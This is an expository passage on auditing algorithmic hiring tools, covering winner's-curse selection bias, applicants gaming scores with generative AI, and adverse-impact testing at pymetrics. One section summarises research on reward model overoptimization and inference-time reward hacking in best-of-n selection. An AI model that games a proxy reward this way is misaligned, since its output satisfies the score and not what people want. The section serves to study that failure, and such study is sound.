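Vendors also select top scorers when they train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on a validation sample. Suppose a vendor tests 20 versions on the same 100 people, and every version has a true correlation of 0.30 with job performance. Each measured correlation would have a standard error of about 0.09. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would on average show a correlation of about 0.47, but the employer would still get a model with a true correlation of 0.30. Testing the versions on the same people makes their errors correlated, which reduces the inflation. If the errors correlated at 0.50, the best version would show about 0.42 on average.

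The remedy is for the vendor to pick its winner first and then test that version once on an untouched sample, which a fitted model needs anyway. The expected result there is 0.30. If the vendor dislikes the result and goes back to try another version, the sample is no longer untouched. An auditor should also ask how many versions the vendor tried. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues that, for research benchmarks, competition encourages more attempts and AI makes each one easier.

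The bias can accumulate when a vendor updates its model regularly. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a process that proposes several changes at each step, measures them on a fresh sample and adopts the best if it appears to be an improvement. If every proposal is slightly harmful, each adopted change still shows a measured gain while true performance declines. For example, if each new version lowers the true correlation by 0.01 and the vendor adopts a new version in eight out of ten update rounds, the correlation falls by 0.08 while the vendor records eight improvements. False improvements become rarer with larger samples and more common with more candidates.

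### Best-of-n selection and reward models

AI researchers have used reward models to measure what happens as selection gets stricter. A reward model scores text and is trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same request, and the software returns the one with the highest reward score.

Picking the highest-scoring of n answers is like hiring the highest-scoring of n applicants. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top score averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean among 10 candidates and 2.51 among 100. If scores correlate 0.30 with true quality, the winner's true quality would average 0.46 standard deviations above the mean among 10 and 0.75 among 100. The main difference is that generating another answer costs very little, so researchers can select far more strictly than employers can.

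In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gradually increased n and plotted the reward score against a better measure of quality. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with the proxies and checked the winners' gold scores.

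The proxy score kept rising as n grew, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to the gold score:

gold gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has shifted the answers from the model's usual ones, α reflects the early benefit, and β reflects the later damage. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it reaches 1.0 when n is about 150 and falls to about 0.66 by n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

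Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold scores mainly to extremal failure, because normal noise alone would only have slowed the improvement. They also mention a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which a proxy that omits relevant features can lead to unlimited losses under certain conditions. The experiments used language models from the GPT-3 era, which are now several generations old. The gold standard was itself a model, so the curves don't show how well either score matched what people wanted.

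### What later experiments found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the better measure.

This rise and fall doesn't always happen. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it "an inevitable property" of best-of-n and related methods, but that is true only when the paper's conditions hold. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the same analysis also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. For example, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the tails of several reward models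 and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, which are less dangerous than heavy-tailed ones.

Gui and colleagues' results suggest that declines are uncommon when selection is moderately strict. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. One model did best when choosing between two answers, but its share of correct answers had fallen by 5.9 percentage points when it chose from 32. Three others lowered the share of correct answers as soon as they had more than one to choose from, with losses of between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

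Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much selection a given amount of training data can support. They liken the problem to choosing among normally distributed candidates using noisy comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the gain could require going from 100 comparisons to about 100 million. Their experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fit this form well, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits almost as well. For an employer, more data justifies stricter selection, but the justified strictness increases slowly as data is added.

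### Checking performance by score band

An auditor can plot the same kind of curve for a hiring model. The auditor sorts people with known outcomes into score bands, calculates average performance in each band and looks for a downturn near the top. As in a validity study, the outcome should not be the model's own training label. If the employer has hired only high scorers, it will need some recruits chosen by lottery to fill the lower bands.

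If the correlation between scores and performance is 0.30, the highest tenth of scorers should perform about 0.21 standard deviations better than the next tenth. The auditor needs over 300 people in each band to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The call centre recruits 50 people a year, so it would have to pool its data with other employers.

Gui and colleagues guard against chance patterns by splitting the data. They use one half to check whether the top band does worse than average and, if so, how strict selection can be before it does harm. They use the other half to test whether that limit improves results. In their six problem cases, the limit raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points. The top-band check predicted well where a limit would help, but a standard measure of ranking accuracy did about as well, so an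 auditor should report both. Neither can show whether selection stricter than the data cover would be safe. Among 400 recruits who represent the whole applicant pool, about four would be in the top 1%, too few to justify a cut there.

The auditor should also examine errors among the top scorers directly. Reading the records of the 20 highest scorers might be enough to find a software fault. Comparing the spread of scores among weak and strong performers would reveal the unequal errors that can make selection worse than a lottery. The auditor needs outcomes as well as scores. Gui and colleagues tried to predict failures from the spread of the top scores alone and did no better than guessing.

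If the top scores turn out to be unreliable, an employer can rank people by a cautious score that subtracts an allowance for uncertainty. This reverses the exploration bonus described earlier, so the employer gives up some of the information that unusual recruits would provide. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting and under strong assumptions, that a cautious score can beat ordinary best-of-n selection.

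### Testing for curvature and comparing cut scores

To test for curvature, the auditor uses everyone's data to predict performance from the score and the squared score. A negative weight on the squared score means that the benefit of a higher score shrinks as scores rise. If the result is 0.30 × score − 0.05 × score², predicted performance peaks at a score of 3. Only about 1 applicant in 740 exceeds that score, so the bend matters little to an employer that hires the top 10%. But people in the middle of the range largely determine the fit, so a smooth curve can miss a sudden drop at the top. The auditor should also fit a separate slope above a high score and compare the result with the bands.

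The most direct check is an experiment with two cut scores. In some hiring rounds, chosen at random, the centre hires its top 10% as usual. In the others, it draws the same number of recruits by lottery from the top 30%. If performance rises in a straight line with score, recruits should average 0.53 in the strict rounds and 0.35 in the lenient ones. A smaller difference would suggest that the score stops predicting performance near the top. If recruits from the strict rounds performed worse, that would suggest that selecting so strictly on the score does harm. The centre would need roughly 450 recruits under each rule to detect the expected difference reliably.

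An auditor who compares two scores should also use each to select the same number of people. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) proves that a less noisy assessment selects better people when the share selected stays the same, but that more noise can raise the average ability of those selected when the cut score stays the same. Suppose an employer rejects only people more than two standard deviations below average. A perfect measure of ability rejects 2% of applicants, and the rest average 0.06 standard deviations above the mean. If noise makes the measurements 1.5 times as spread out and the cut score doesn't change, that average rises to 0.12, but only because 9% of applicants are now rejected instead of 2%.

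### Whether performance keeps rising with test scores

The best evidence about the top of the score range comes from conventional aptitude tests. In *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings*, Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011) compared the "more is better" hypothesis, that performance continues to rise with ability, with the "good enough" hypothesis, that ability above some threshold makes no further difference. Earlier studies had found a roughly linear relationship between ability and performance but were not sensitive enough to detect a change at the top.

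The researchers used four data sets covering 170,286 people, according to NeoAcademic's *Gladwell Was Wrong* (2011). The largest had SAT scores and first-year grades for more than 150,000 students at 110 colleges. Another had aptitude scores and later job evaluations for more than 5,000 soldiers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?* The other two compared high school tests with college grades. In all four, performance kept rising with scores throughout the range, contrary to the good-enough hypothesis.

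This is good evidence against a general ceiling on the value of cognitive ability, but three of the four data sets measured grades rather than job performance. It also provides little evidence about learned models, which can pick up signals that no test designer would have included.

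## When applicants learn what the score rewards

The checks described so far assume that applicants don't change their behaviour in response to the scoring. But people who want a job have good reason to find out what raises their scores, and some ways of raising a score make it a less accurate predictor of job performance, which is the adversarial kind of Goodhart failure.

Suppose the call centre's vendor adds a written exercise in which applicants reply to an angry customer, and the new score still correlates at 0.30 with later performance. Three applicants each raise their score by one standard deviation. Ana gets better at calming people down by spending a year on a shop's complaints desk. Ben only learns which phrases the scoring rewards. Carla misrepresents herself by getting a friend to write her reply.

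The centre predicts that an applicant who scores one standard deviation higher will perform 0.30 standard deviations better. If Ana's year at the desk improved her work by that much, the prediction is right. Ben's work hasn't changed, so the prediction for him is 0.30 standard deviations too high, although his score still partly reflects his own writing. Carla's score contains no information about her, so the centre's best estimate of her performance would be the applicants' average.

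Preparation harms the ranking only if it raises some applicants' scores more than others'. If every applicant learned the same phrases and gained the same amount, the centre's predictions would all be too high, but the ranking and the correlation would stay the same. If the gains varied as widely as the original scores and were unrelated to ability, the variance of the scores would double and the correlation would fall to 0.30/√2, or 0.21. Real improvement can also lower the correlation by bringing everyone to the same standard, but then the centre gets better agents no matter whom it picks.

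### Why Frankel and Kartik would use the score less

How much people prepare depends on how much the score counts. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, build a model around this. Each person has a natural score, η, which they would get if nobody acted on it, and a gaming ability, γ. The decision-maker wants to know η but sees only the actual score, x, and gives each person a rating of βx plus a constant. People want high ratings, so they raise their scores in proportion to the weight β:

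x = η + mβγ

Here m measures how easy the score is to manipulate. Suppose m is 1, η and γ are independent with a variance of 1 each, and the constant removes any average error. The rating then differs from η because it reflects only a share β of each person's natural score and adds β²γ from gaming. The average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴.

An employer that fits its model before anyone knows about it will see natural scores and choose a weight of 1. Once applicants respond, the average squared error is 1, the same as if the employer had ignored the score and rated everyone as average. If the employer then refits the model, the regression gives a weight of 0.50. That lower weight discourages gaming, so the next refit gives 0.80. The one after that gives 0.61, and the weight eventually settles at about 0.68. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is lower than the one refitting settles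 on.

| Weight on the score | How the employer arrives at it | Correlation of actual and natural scores | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fits the model once, before applicants respond | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Refits until the weight stops changing | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Allows for how applicants will respond | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 0 | Ignores the score | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the employer's current data, so a slightly lower weight barely reduces the fit. But the lower weight also reduces gaming, which improves the data. To keep this benefit, the employer has to go against its own analysis. At a weight of 0.59, a regression on the latest data would give 0.74, and adopting that weight would bring the gaming back. An auditor who finds that a manipulable score deserves more weight than it gets should therefore ask whether the employer is keeping the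 weight low on purpose.

The call centre could apply this result by giving the exercise less weight relative to an interview that is harder to prepare for. Multiplying every score by 0.59 wouldn't work, because the ranking would stay the same and so would the reward for preparing. The call centre could also hire by lottery from a broad band of good scores, so that a few extra points matter less. Frankel and Kartik mention work by Braverman and Garg that supports random allocation when the decision is yes or no. If hundreds of other employers use the same vendor's score, applicants will prepare for it anyway. One small employer will then gain little from either change, and the vendor has more power to change the incentive.

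The result assumes that gaming ability is worthless to the employer. If people who prepare well for a test also learn a new job quickly, the centre may want the score to partly reflect how well applicants prepare. Frankel and Kartik find that their conclusion still holds when the decision-maker cares a little about gaming ability, but can reverse when the decision-maker cares a lot.

### Faking and coaching before ChatGPT

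Personality questionnaires are an old example, because applicants can often guess which answer an employer would like. *Faking Personality Assessment*, a review by the test publisher Hogrefe, cites research in which 32% of respondents admitted exaggerating their good traits on questionnaires and 15% admitted giving false answers. Applicants also score higher than other people on desirable traits, especially emotional stability. Their scores predict performance less well than those of people with nothing at stake, in some comparisons less than half as well. We would expect this if people fake to different degrees.

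Test designers have tried to correct for faking by adding questions that few people can honestly answer in the most flattering way. But according to Hogrefe, answers to such questions also reflect real conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. Using these answers to correct personality scores often fails to improve predictions and sometimes makes the predictions worse.

Ability tests are harder to fake, but coaching can raise scores on them. In 1989, a National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the General Aptitude Test Battery, the government test whose validity studies Sackett and colleagues later re-examined. The committee warned that the test was vulnerable to coaching, partly because its tight time limits favored people who knew how to pace themselves. Few applicants had much reason to seek coaching while the test mattered little, so the existing validity studies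 could not show what would happen if many employers relied on it.

### Cover letters on a freelancing platform

Generative AI lets applicants do some kinds of preparation with almost no effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies the effect on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs with a price and a written proposal, much like a cover letter. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, split at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023, the platform introduced a tool that writes proposals from the job description and the worker's profile. Employers can't see who used it.

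To measure how well a proposal fitted its job, the researchers had a language model grade it on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had understood the task. Criteria about tailoring counted double, and a proposal copied almost word for word from an earlier one got no credit for tailoring. The result was a score from 0 to 18. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

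In that earlier period, workers who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals, and employers valued them. A score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as a price cut of about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value these proposals, since among the workers they hired, each extra point was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating. Much of this association came from effort, which employers couldn't observe directly.

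After ChatGPT's release, the average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, and it reached 11.9 for proposals written with the platform's tool. Among those proposals, the ones that took more time now tended to score lower. Employers' willingness to pay for a better proposal fell by about 40%. The estimated link between the score and five-star completion fell to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about half a percentage point either way. Effort still predicted completion almost as well as before, but proposals no longer showed how much effort an applicant had made.

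Scores varied more after ChatGPT than before, so the loss of information did not come from proposals all looking alike. Even if every sentence in an AI-written proposal is true, the employer loses the evidence that the worker spent time on it. In the terms used above, many of these workers are in Ben's position rather than Carla's.

A comparison of two periods can mix the effect of AI with other changes, such as different workers or jobs, but the timing of the change in scores helps separate them. When Galdin and Silbert compared each worker's proposals with the same worker's earlier ones, scores were stable until ChatGPT's release and jumped when the platform introduced its own tool. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a separate study of the same platform, reports that the company released the tool without advance notice, so workers could not have prepared for it. But GPT-4 had come out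 only a month earlier, which makes it harder to attribute the jump to the tool alone. Ratings also exist only for hired workers, and the later sample contains 1,659 of them, compared with 8,185 in the earlier one.

To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert fitted an economic model to data from before ChatGPT and simulated the same market without proposals. Workers in the top fifth of ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This was partly because more able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when employers could judge only by price and reputation. These figures are for a simulated market in which writing carries no information at all, not observed changes in hiring, and Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from workers' prices and effort. Employers in the simulation were no worse off, because lower wages made up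 for weaker workers, so an employer might not notice such a change in its own accounts.

### When a language model reads the application

Employers now use language models to evaluate applications as well, which gives applicants another way to raise their scores without being better at the job. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested whether models favour résumés they wrote themselves. The researchers compared 2,245 résumés that people wrote before generative AI became common with equivalent versions written by language models. They report the first evidence that this self-preference can distort the evaluation of candidates.

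An applicant then benefits from happening to use the same model as the employer. This is close to the worst case in Frankel and Kartik's model, because the advantage differs between people and probably has little to do with how well they work. An auditor can check for this advantage by having several models rewrite the same résumés without changing the facts. This also tests whether scores stay stable when irrelevant details change.

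Applicants also respond to what they believe an algorithm rewards, even if nobody has told them. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (Goergen, De Bellis and Klesse, 2026) reports research with more than 13,000 participants. People who thought an algorithm was judging them emphasised their analytical strengths and played down empathy and creativity, so they presented themselves in more similar ways. A call centre that tells applicants an AI will assess them could therefore get less evidence of the patience it is looking for.

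### Forced-choice personality tests

Language models can answer personality questionnaires too. *Can a computer outfake a human?* (Phillips and Robie, 2023) compared students' answers with those of four models that were given a job description and asked for ideal answers. According to Hogrefe's review of this study and a later one by the same researchers, the models generally produced more desirable profiles than students who were also trying to. A 2025 experiment found no consistent advantage for ChatGPT over people. All these studies used models that are now old.

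Both people and models had more trouble faking forced-choice tests, in which the test-taker picks the statement that fits best from several that sound equally good. *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* cites earlier evidence that well-designed tests of this kind also predict work outcomes better than ordinary questionnaires.

But forced choice makes it harder for an employer to compare people. When a person must choose between a careful answer and a sociable one, a higher score for one trait means a lower score for the other, so the scores describe the person's traits relative to each other. Chawota (2026) found in *It's All Relative* that tests whose scores were more relative in this way had weaker construct validity, meaning they measured the intended traits less well, but their average scores shifted less when people faked.

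Supervision matters especially for ability tests. Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf (2024) compared language models on number-series and verbal tests because many applicants take such tests at home. Psychologists used to consider these tests harder to fake than personality questionnaires, since applicants had to know the right answer, but a language model can now supply it.

### Stable average scores after ChatGPT

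If this kind of cheating were widespread, average scores should have risen. Dabdoub and Pool (2026), in *Testing After ChatGPT*, checked employers' records for such a rise on two cognitive tests and one personality test. They found changes near zero, in different directions, and concluded there was little evidence of large-scale score inflation. Akhtar (2026), in *Can Candidates Use AI to Cheat on Assessments, and Does It Matter?*, adds that the records covered over a million applicants in the 27 months before and after ChatGPT's release. Akhtar runs a company that sells assessments, so he has an interest in reassuring employers. He reports that the researchers explain the result by the cognitive test's time limit and by the personality questions appearing one at a time, both of which make it harder to copy questions into another program.

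Applicants' own reports also suggest that use of generative AI was limited at first. *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments* (Robie, Wingate and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,675 applicants in the third quarter of 2024. Fewer than 3% admitted using generative AI alone, though up to 19% reported using it together with tools such as search engines. Reported use had increased by a second survey in 2025. Warnings reduced reported use, although they may also make people less willing to admit using AI. Applicants who reported using AI did not have systematically different job-fit scores, but those scores came from the assessment itself, not from later work.

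This is good evidence against a large general rise in scores on those tests up to early 2025, when the records end, but much weaker evidence that the scores still predict performance. Suppose 10 of the call centre's 500 applicants, all of average ability, get help that puts their scores two standard deviations above the mean. The average score rises by only 0.04 standard deviations. But those 10 get a fifth of the 50 jobs, and the average performance of the recruits falls from 0.53 to 0.44 standard deviations above the applicants' mean.

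Validity can fall without any change in the distribution of scores. Suppose half the applicants submit answers produced by someone or something else, and these answers get the same distribution of scores as genuine ones. The average and spread don't change, but the correlation with performance falls from 0.30 to 0.15. This is a realistic possibility for personality tests. Akhtar reports a colleague's argument that a language model without a target profile tends to give generic answers, which would not raise the average much.

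The evidence from Freelancer.com and from operational tests is compatible because it concerns different inputs and outcomes. Unsupervised writing with no time limit lost its value as a signal in one large market. Scores on timed tests showed no general inflation over roughly the same period, but Dabdoub and Pool report no result on validity. An auditor should be most suspicious of models that use cover letters, résumés or written answers, especially if the vendor trained them on text from before 2023. Timed tests are less of a concern, but the auditor still needs new validity data for them.

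### How to audit applicants' responses

The table shows what an auditor should expect from five checks if most of a rise in scores comes from one kind of response.

| Check | Real improvement | Preparation for the score alone | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score distribution over time | Rises | Rises | May rise, perhaps only near the top |
| Validity by hiring cohort | Usually holds | Falls if people prepare unequally | Falls |
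| Supervised retest | Score holds | Score holds | Score falls |
| First and latest scores of repeat takers | Latest predicts better | First predicts better | First predicts better |
| Measure kept out of the decision | Rises with the score | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Tracking the distribution takes little work and gives the earliest warning, but it doesn't distinguish between the causes of a shift, which can include a different mix of applicants. The auditor should look at the top of the range as well as the average. In the example with 10 helped applicants, the rise in the average is smaller than its standard error of 0.045, but the number of people scoring more than two standard deviations above the old mean goes from about 11 to about 21, which would rarely happen by chance. This check requires raw scores, because any drift will disappear if the vendor rescales scores each year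 to keep the average the same.

Re-estimating validity means repeating the criterion-related study for people hired in different periods, as Galdin and Silbert did for workers hired before and after ChatGPT. This detects a loss of validity directly but needs many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correlation from 0.30 to 0.15 at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 630 hires in each period, and more if the range of scores is narrow. The auditor should also compare how well people with the same score perform in each period, because if everyone has prepared equally, the correlation will hold while performance at every score falls.

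A supervised retest with a different version of the exercise would expose Carla but not Ben, who knows the right phrases and can use them under supervision too. Honest high scorers will also do somewhat worse on the retest, because some of them were lucky the first time. With a reliability of 0.80, someone who scored 2 should score about 1.6 on average, and about 1 in 40 honest people at that level will score below 0.4. The centre should therefore use the retest to estimate how common misrepresentation is, not to accuse individuals. A better design is to assign some applicants at random to take the exercise under supervision from the start, so that they aren't selected for a lucky first score.

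Applicants who retake the test usually gain, and the auditor has to work out why. Some were unlucky the first time. If the rest have become better at the work, their latest score should predict performance better than their first. If they have only learned the exercise, the first score should predict it at least as well. The comparison has to allow for the fact that the centre hired on the later score, which narrows that score's range among the people hired. If preparation matters, the centre can give every applicant the same practice material. Applicants will still prepare on their own, but the differences in preparation that distort the ranking will be smaller.

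The last check is to collect a measure that the centre doesn't use in its decision. The centre could record a short practice call with each applicant, promise that it won't affect hiring, and have people rate the recordings later. Applicants have no reason to prepare for it, and in Frankel and Kartik's model a measure with no weight reveals the natural score exactly. If scores on the written exercise rise over the years while ratings of the practice calls don't, applicants are probably preparing for the exercise or getting help with it. A supervised retest can show which. Unlike a validity study, the comparison includes the people the centre rejected and doesn't take a year. But some applicants won't try hard on a call that doesn't count, others won't believe the promise, and the measure stops working as a check once the centre starts using it to hire.

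## Testing for group differences, and the law that asks for it

Some applicants can't afford coaching or a paid AI tool, so preparation can widen the gaps between groups as well as weaken the link between score and performance. An audit of group outcomes measures these gaps. US employers have had a legal reason to run one since the 1970s, but the federal government is now trying to remove most of that reason.

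### The impact ratio and its significance test

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, a substantially lower selection rate for one group. Small samples can produce low ratios by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues also required the difference to be statistically significant. They used this test:

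z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If an employer's procedure favoured neither group, chance would produce a difference of 1.96 standard errors or more, in either direction, 5% of the time.

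Suppose the call centre's 500 applicants include 300 White and 200 Black people, and it hires 36 White applicants (12%) and 14 Black applicants (7%). The impact ratio is 0.58, far below four-fifths. With p at 10%, however, z is 0.05/0.027, or 1.83, just short of significance. If the next year's numbers were the same, the two rounds together would give a z of 2.58. Combining rounds for the same job and model is therefore a sensible way to enlarge the sample.

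Many developers overestimate the legal force of the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* explains that federal agencies introduced it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate. Courts have generally relied on significance tests, and some also ask whether the gap is large enough to matter. Whether the ratio of two groups' selection rates is above or below 0.8 therefore does not settle whether an employer discriminated.

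### What pooling hid at pymetrics

At pymetrics, the pooled selection-rate ratio for Black applicants is 0.90. It is based on about 155,000 applications from Black applicants and at least three times as many from White applicants, so z is about 40. Chance can't explain the gap in selection rates, but the ratio is above the four-fifths threshold. The pooled data therefore show no adverse impact under the combined standard, which requires both a significant gap and a ratio below four-fifths.

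Under the federal guidelines, employers should make the comparison separately for each job. For Black applicants, 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data, and 136 of those had both a low ratio and a significant difference. Even if no model produced a real difference between the groups, about 20 of the 772 positions would reach a z of 1.96 against Black applicants by chance. The researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard so that, on average, at most 5% of the flagged positions are false alarms. That left 82 positions, the 10.6% mentioned earlier. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions remained.

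The corrected figure is the better estimate of how common the problem is, but a regulator choosing which employers to investigate might reasonably start from the longer list. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed if the models had recommended everyone at the flagged positions at the rate of the most selected group.

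Pooling can hide adverse impact in two ways. Positions where a group does well can offset positions where it does badly. Or members of the group may apply mostly to positions where most people pass, as in this invented example:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | 0.75 |
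| Position B | 60 of 150 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 105 of 200 (52.5%) | 1.05 |

Both positions fail the four-fifths rule, yet the models appear to slightly favour Black applicants when the two are combined. Grouping positions by occupation can also hide adverse impact. In the pymetrics data, the ratio for Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs was 0.81, which passes the rule, but 8 of those 48 positions showed adverse impact after the correction. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation with overall ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

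About 60% of applicants had no race on record, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this led them to undercount the positions with adverse impact and the people affected. The ratios could also be wrong in either direction if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't. Without records of job performance, the researchers could not tell whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with smaller gaps.

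### Applicants whom every model rejects

Testing each position separately can miss a different kind of harm, in which the same person is screened out everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a market in which many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms. At pymetrics, 42 models screened applicants for more than one company, and even different models scored applicants on mostly the same games.

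Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have received none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, compared with about 1 in 6,000 under the same assumption. The researchers' baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed share of people with no recommendation exceeded it for every number of applications.

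They contrast this with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rejections closely matched what would be expected if the companies decided independently. But the experimenters designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Employers with good judgement would tend to reject the same weak applicants even if they decided independently, so the contrast does not show how much of the pattern comes from sharing a vendor.

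A simulation gives better evidence that the rejected applicants were not unsuitable for every job. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52 models. An applicant who chose among realistic positions would need about 25 applications to bring the chance of failing them all below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

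### The vendor's four-fifths check

Wilson and colleagues audited the code of the same vendor, pymetrics, in 2020 and reached a more reassuring conclusion, though they did not examine validity. The company claimed that it tested each model against the four-fifths rule before releasing it, and it paid the researchers to check. They read the source code, examined seven models and found that the software did what the company claimed.

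Both sets of findings can be correct. Wilson and colleagues checked a test that pymetrics ran before release, on people in its own database, while Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened to real applicants at each position. The applicants for a particular job may differ from the people in the database, and a model that barely passes on one sample will often fail on the next. An audit of a vendor's testing procedure therefore needs a second stage, in which the auditor recalculates the ratios for the applicants who used the tool.

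### When the ratio becomes the target

According to Raghavan and Kim, developers often compare groups' selection rates before release, remove the inputs that contribute most to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. This turns the ratio of these rates from a sign of possible problems into a target, so the selection effects described earlier apply to it.

Suppose a model would recommend 50% of White applicants and 35% of Black applicants, a true ratio of 0.70. In a test sample with 200 people from each group, the model has about a 13% chance of showing a ratio of at least 0.80. A developer who tries ten such versions, with independent errors, has about a 75% chance of finding at least one that reaches 0.80. The chance is lower, but still well above 13%, if the developer tests all ten on the same people.

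A developer can also raise the true ratio by making the score worse. Suppose Black applicants at the call centre score half a standard deviation lower on average than White applicants, and the score has a correlation of 0.30 with performance in each group. At a cut score that passes half the White applicants, 31% of Black applicants pass, a ratio of 0.62. The developer then adds random numbers to every score until the scores within each group are twice as spread out. With the cut reset to pass half the White applicants, 40% of Black applicants pass and the ratio just reaches 0.80, but the correlation with performance falls to 0.15. Removing useful inputs could have a similar effect. A report that gave only the ratio would show an improvement.

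The result also depends on the cut score. With the original gap of half a standard deviation, the ratio is 0.87 if the centre passes 90% of White applicants, but 0.37 if it passes only 10%. Raghavan and Kim warn that a developer could choose the cut so that the ratio looks acceptable while the ranking still favours one group. Some pymetrics clients wanted recommendations in five tiers, but Bommasani and colleagues analysed only the standard cut of 0.5, so their ratios don't describe the applicants who reached the top tier.

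Strict selection can also make a small gap look worse than a large one. In Raghavan and Kim's example, an employer that hires 2% of White applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. One that hires 90% and 73% has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, though the second gap affects far more Black applicants. An auditor should therefore report the selection rates and the number of people behind them at every cutoff the employer uses.

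### The case for searching for less discriminatory models

Searching for a model with a smaller group difference is still worthwhile despite these problems, but it requires more care. Developers can often build many models that predict about equally well but select different people. If two models' predictions both have a correlation of 0.30 with performance, but their impact ratios are 0.62 and 0.85, the employer loses no accuracy by choosing the second, and more applicants from the disadvantaged group are selected. Developers who optimise only for accuracy have no reason to look for that second model. Raghavan and Kim cite recent evidence that such a search may reduce accuracy only mildly.

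US law has long given employers some reason to look for alternatives with less adverse impact, because an applicant can win a case by showing that the employer refused one that served its needs equally well. Raghavan and Kim note that few cases succeed this way. An outsider can rarely prove that such an alternative existed, because the developer has the data and the rejected versions.

During testing, a developer has information that a court will later lack, especially the outcomes of the people in the training data. The developer can use it to examine accuracy and errors within each group, as well as selection rates. Raghavan and Kim also value the older practice in which a psychologist weighs validity against adverse impact and tries to understand what causes a gap, a step that software enforcing a fixed ratio skips.

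An auditor can tell an honest search from tuning for the test largely by the developer's records. The developer should keep the results for every version it tried, including how well each predicted an outcome worth predicting, and test the chosen version once on people whose data it has not used before. If the impact ratio rose and validity did not fall on new people, the search found a better model. If validity fell as the gap narrowed, the developer should report by how much and justify the tradeoff.

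### Equal selection rates with unequal predictions

An employer can select two groups at the same rate and still misjudge one of them. In differential prediction, the same score forecasts different average performance for members of different groups. The usual test goes back to a 1968 study of college grades by the psychologist Anne Cleary. The auditor uses regression to fit this equation to people with known outcomes:

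performance = a + b × score + c × group + d × (score × group)

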